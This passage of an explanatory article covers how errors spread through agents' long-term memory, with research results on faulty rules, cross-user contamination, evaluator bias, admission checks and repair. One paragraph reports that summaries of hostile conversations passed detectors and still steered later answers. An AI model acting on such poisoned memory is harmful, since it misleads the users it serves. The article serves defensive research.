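Here q is the chance that a new rule draws on at least one run in which the agent had a faulty rule in its prompt. α is the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η is the chance that the memory accepts it.

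Suppose 10% of stored runs had the cache lesson in the prompt, and each new rule draws on five runs chosen at random. Then q, the chance that at least one of the five had the lesson, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If α is 40% and η is 90%, about 15% of all new rules are faulty and derive from the cache lesson. Deleting the lesson stops agents from reading it, but the old runs stay in the store, and new rules drawn from them can still repeat it.

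Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design that stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the system retrieves similar runs. It either gives them to the agent unchanged or has a model use them to write new guidance, in the form of action patterns, an overall strategy or warnings. The system discards this guidance after the task, which makes η zero, although bad guidance can still influence later tasks by shaping a run that is stored.

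To choose among these four options, the system looks at up to ten similar past tasks. It gives each option a score:

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln(number of similar tasks) / number of times the option was used)

The second term favors options the system has used less. With ten similar tasks, it adds 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times. The guidance is still ordinary text, but the system chooses how to produce it using a numerical value estimate and a count of past uses.

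Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others, in which agents stored runs, rules or both. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, a simulated shopping site called WebShop, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows success rates averaged over the three benchmarks.

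| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Rules | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Runs and rules | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Runs, with new guidance discarded after use | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but adding stored rules to stored runs usually made the agents worse. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, agents that kept both succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 9.4% for agents with no memory. Gemma was an exception on ScienceWorld, where it did best with both runs and rules, succeeding 56.3% of the time.

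Although Anti-Persistence wrote new guidance, it averaged fewer model calls per task (9.3) than stored runs (9.5) or stored rules (10.2). It saved calls by sometimes using the old runs directly.

Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its runs, which the other designs do not, so the table does not isolate the effect of discarding rules. A separate test kept the method the same but stored the guidance for later tasks:

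| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four cases. Agents reusing bad rules could explain this, even if those rules produced no new ones. To check whether bad rules led to more bad rules, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is only an association, because a rule and its descendants can both look harmful without being wrong if agents retrieve them mainly on hard tasks.

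*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Shang and colleagues that gives more direct evidence. In it, an agent repeatedly turned its own runs into new skills. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

In both studies, each agent reused only its own memory. The same thing would probably happen in a common memory, because any agent could read the faulty rule and reproduce it in its own runs. The error could also be harder to notice. If ten agents follow the cache lesson and eventually fix their builds, the memory contains ten successful runs that all begin by clearing the cache.

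### Notes that are right for one user and wrong for another

A memory can cause mistakes even when every entry is true. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent takes information that is valid for one user and applies it to another.

For example, a user in London might tell an agent that the day comes before the month in dates. The agent stores this as "The day comes first in dates." A user in New York then asks it to pay an invoice due on 03/04. The agent reads this as April 3 instead of March 4 and pays 30 days late.

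Neither user made a mistake. The two users are like environments that respond differently to the same action, so more votes on the note would not help. The note needs a label limiting it to the London user.

A language model might recognize some false entries on its own. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that, across 20 models, the persistence of planted information depended on its type, not on model size. The models corrected false facts that conflicted with their own knowledge. But a model has no prior knowledge of a particular user's date format, so it has little reason to doubt a false entry about the format.

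### Whether a memory passes on an evaluator's bias

If an evaluator decides which runs to keep, its biases can enter the memory too. If all agents use the same evaluator, their entries could all carry the same bias, much like the errors that reward models share.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent wrote four answers to each question and an evaluator that preferred long answers chose which one to store. A second agent read the stored answers before answering new questions. Liu measured how far the second agent's scores differed from those of an agent whose memory came from an unbiased evaluator.

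With DeepSeek V4-Chat, an older model, the difference was 13.18 over three runs (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10). When a language model summarized the stored answers first, the difference fell to 2.03, probably because summaries are shorter. Liu measured a difference of zero with two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (three runs) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (only one run).

Liu also tried an evaluator that favored answers with phrases such as "studies show". An early run suggested that this bias spread as well, but 15 controlled runs showed no effect.

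The comparison between models used only 12 questions to build the memory and six to test it. The evaluator's choices also increased the average length of the stored answers only slightly, from 290 words to 298. Answers that scored well for length may have differed in other ways, such as fluency. The study shows that a memory can pass on a length preference in one model, but it gives little reason to expect the same with current models or other biases.

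### Checking entries before storing them

Systems can check an entry before any agent reads it. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the source text supports each new fact. The model rates each fact five times, and the system stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested this on pairs of facts, one correct and one with a changed detail. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, their reported rates correspond to these counts:

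| Source | Correct facts stored | Altered facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Shorter conversations about a speaker's life | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

On short artificial texts, only 1.2% of the stored facts were wrong, and the check rejected no correct ones. In long conversations, it stopped 35 altered facts but also rejected 21 (42%) of the correct ones. The evidence for these correct facts was often implicit or spread over many turns, which made them harder to confirm. With two stronger judges, fewer than 20% of the facts stored from long conversations were wrong, compared with 34% with Qwen2.5-32B.

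The five ratings take about a third of a second per fact. A faster version reads the model's probability of answering "yes" to a single question, which takes about 25 milliseconds. It did as well as the five ratings or better on the artificial texts, but worse on long conversations.

The check tests whether the source supports an entry, not whether the entry is true. It would reject "Alice graduated in 2015" if the source gives 2012, but accept 2012 even if the source is wrong. For the same reason, it can miss errors that agents then reproduce. If an agent cleared the cache and read the log before it succeeded, the run supports the rule "Clear the cache, then read the log", so the check would accept the rule even if it is wrong.

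Judging whether a rule is useful is harder. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 review each new rule before an agent could store it. On WebShop, this raised the success rate of agents that stored only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule can pass review and still be worse than guidance written for the current task.

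The timing of a check also matters. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied hostile conversations that agents had summarized for later use. The summaries could pass standard detectors and still influence later answers. Removing the hostile text before summarizing substantially reduced this influence, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave it intact.

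### Recording origins and separating stores

No admission check catches everything, so operators also need a way to repair a memory. A record of origin lists the runs that produced each rule and the rules in the agent's prompt during each run. If the cache lesson turns out to be wrong, an operator can use these records to find every run and rule that derives from it, directly or indirectly.

The records include which rules an agent read, but not whether it used them. In the earlier example, 41% of all new rules descend from the cache lesson, and 40% of those are faulty. Deleting every descendant would remove three good rules for every two faulty ones. To keep the good ones, someone would have to check each rule separately. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that tracking origins and deleting entries take more resources as a store grows.

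An operator can instead restore a saved copy of the whole memory. Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't require a record of where each entry came from. But it removes everything the agents have learned since the copy was saved, so repairing an error that went unnoticed for three weeks means losing three weeks of lessons.

Separating users' memories limits how far an error can spread. An operator can give each user a private memory, or label every entry with its owner and let agents retrieve only the entries the current user is allowed to see. The New York user's agent would then never read the London user's note about dates.

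But separation prevents useful lessons from spreading. In new layouts, the MemCo agents did worse with only their own memories than with only the global memory. As a compromise, MemCo keeps detailed runs private and shares only general rules. This works if each rule includes the conditions under which it holds. Removing the London user's name from the note about dates, for example, would turn one person's preference into a rule for everyone.
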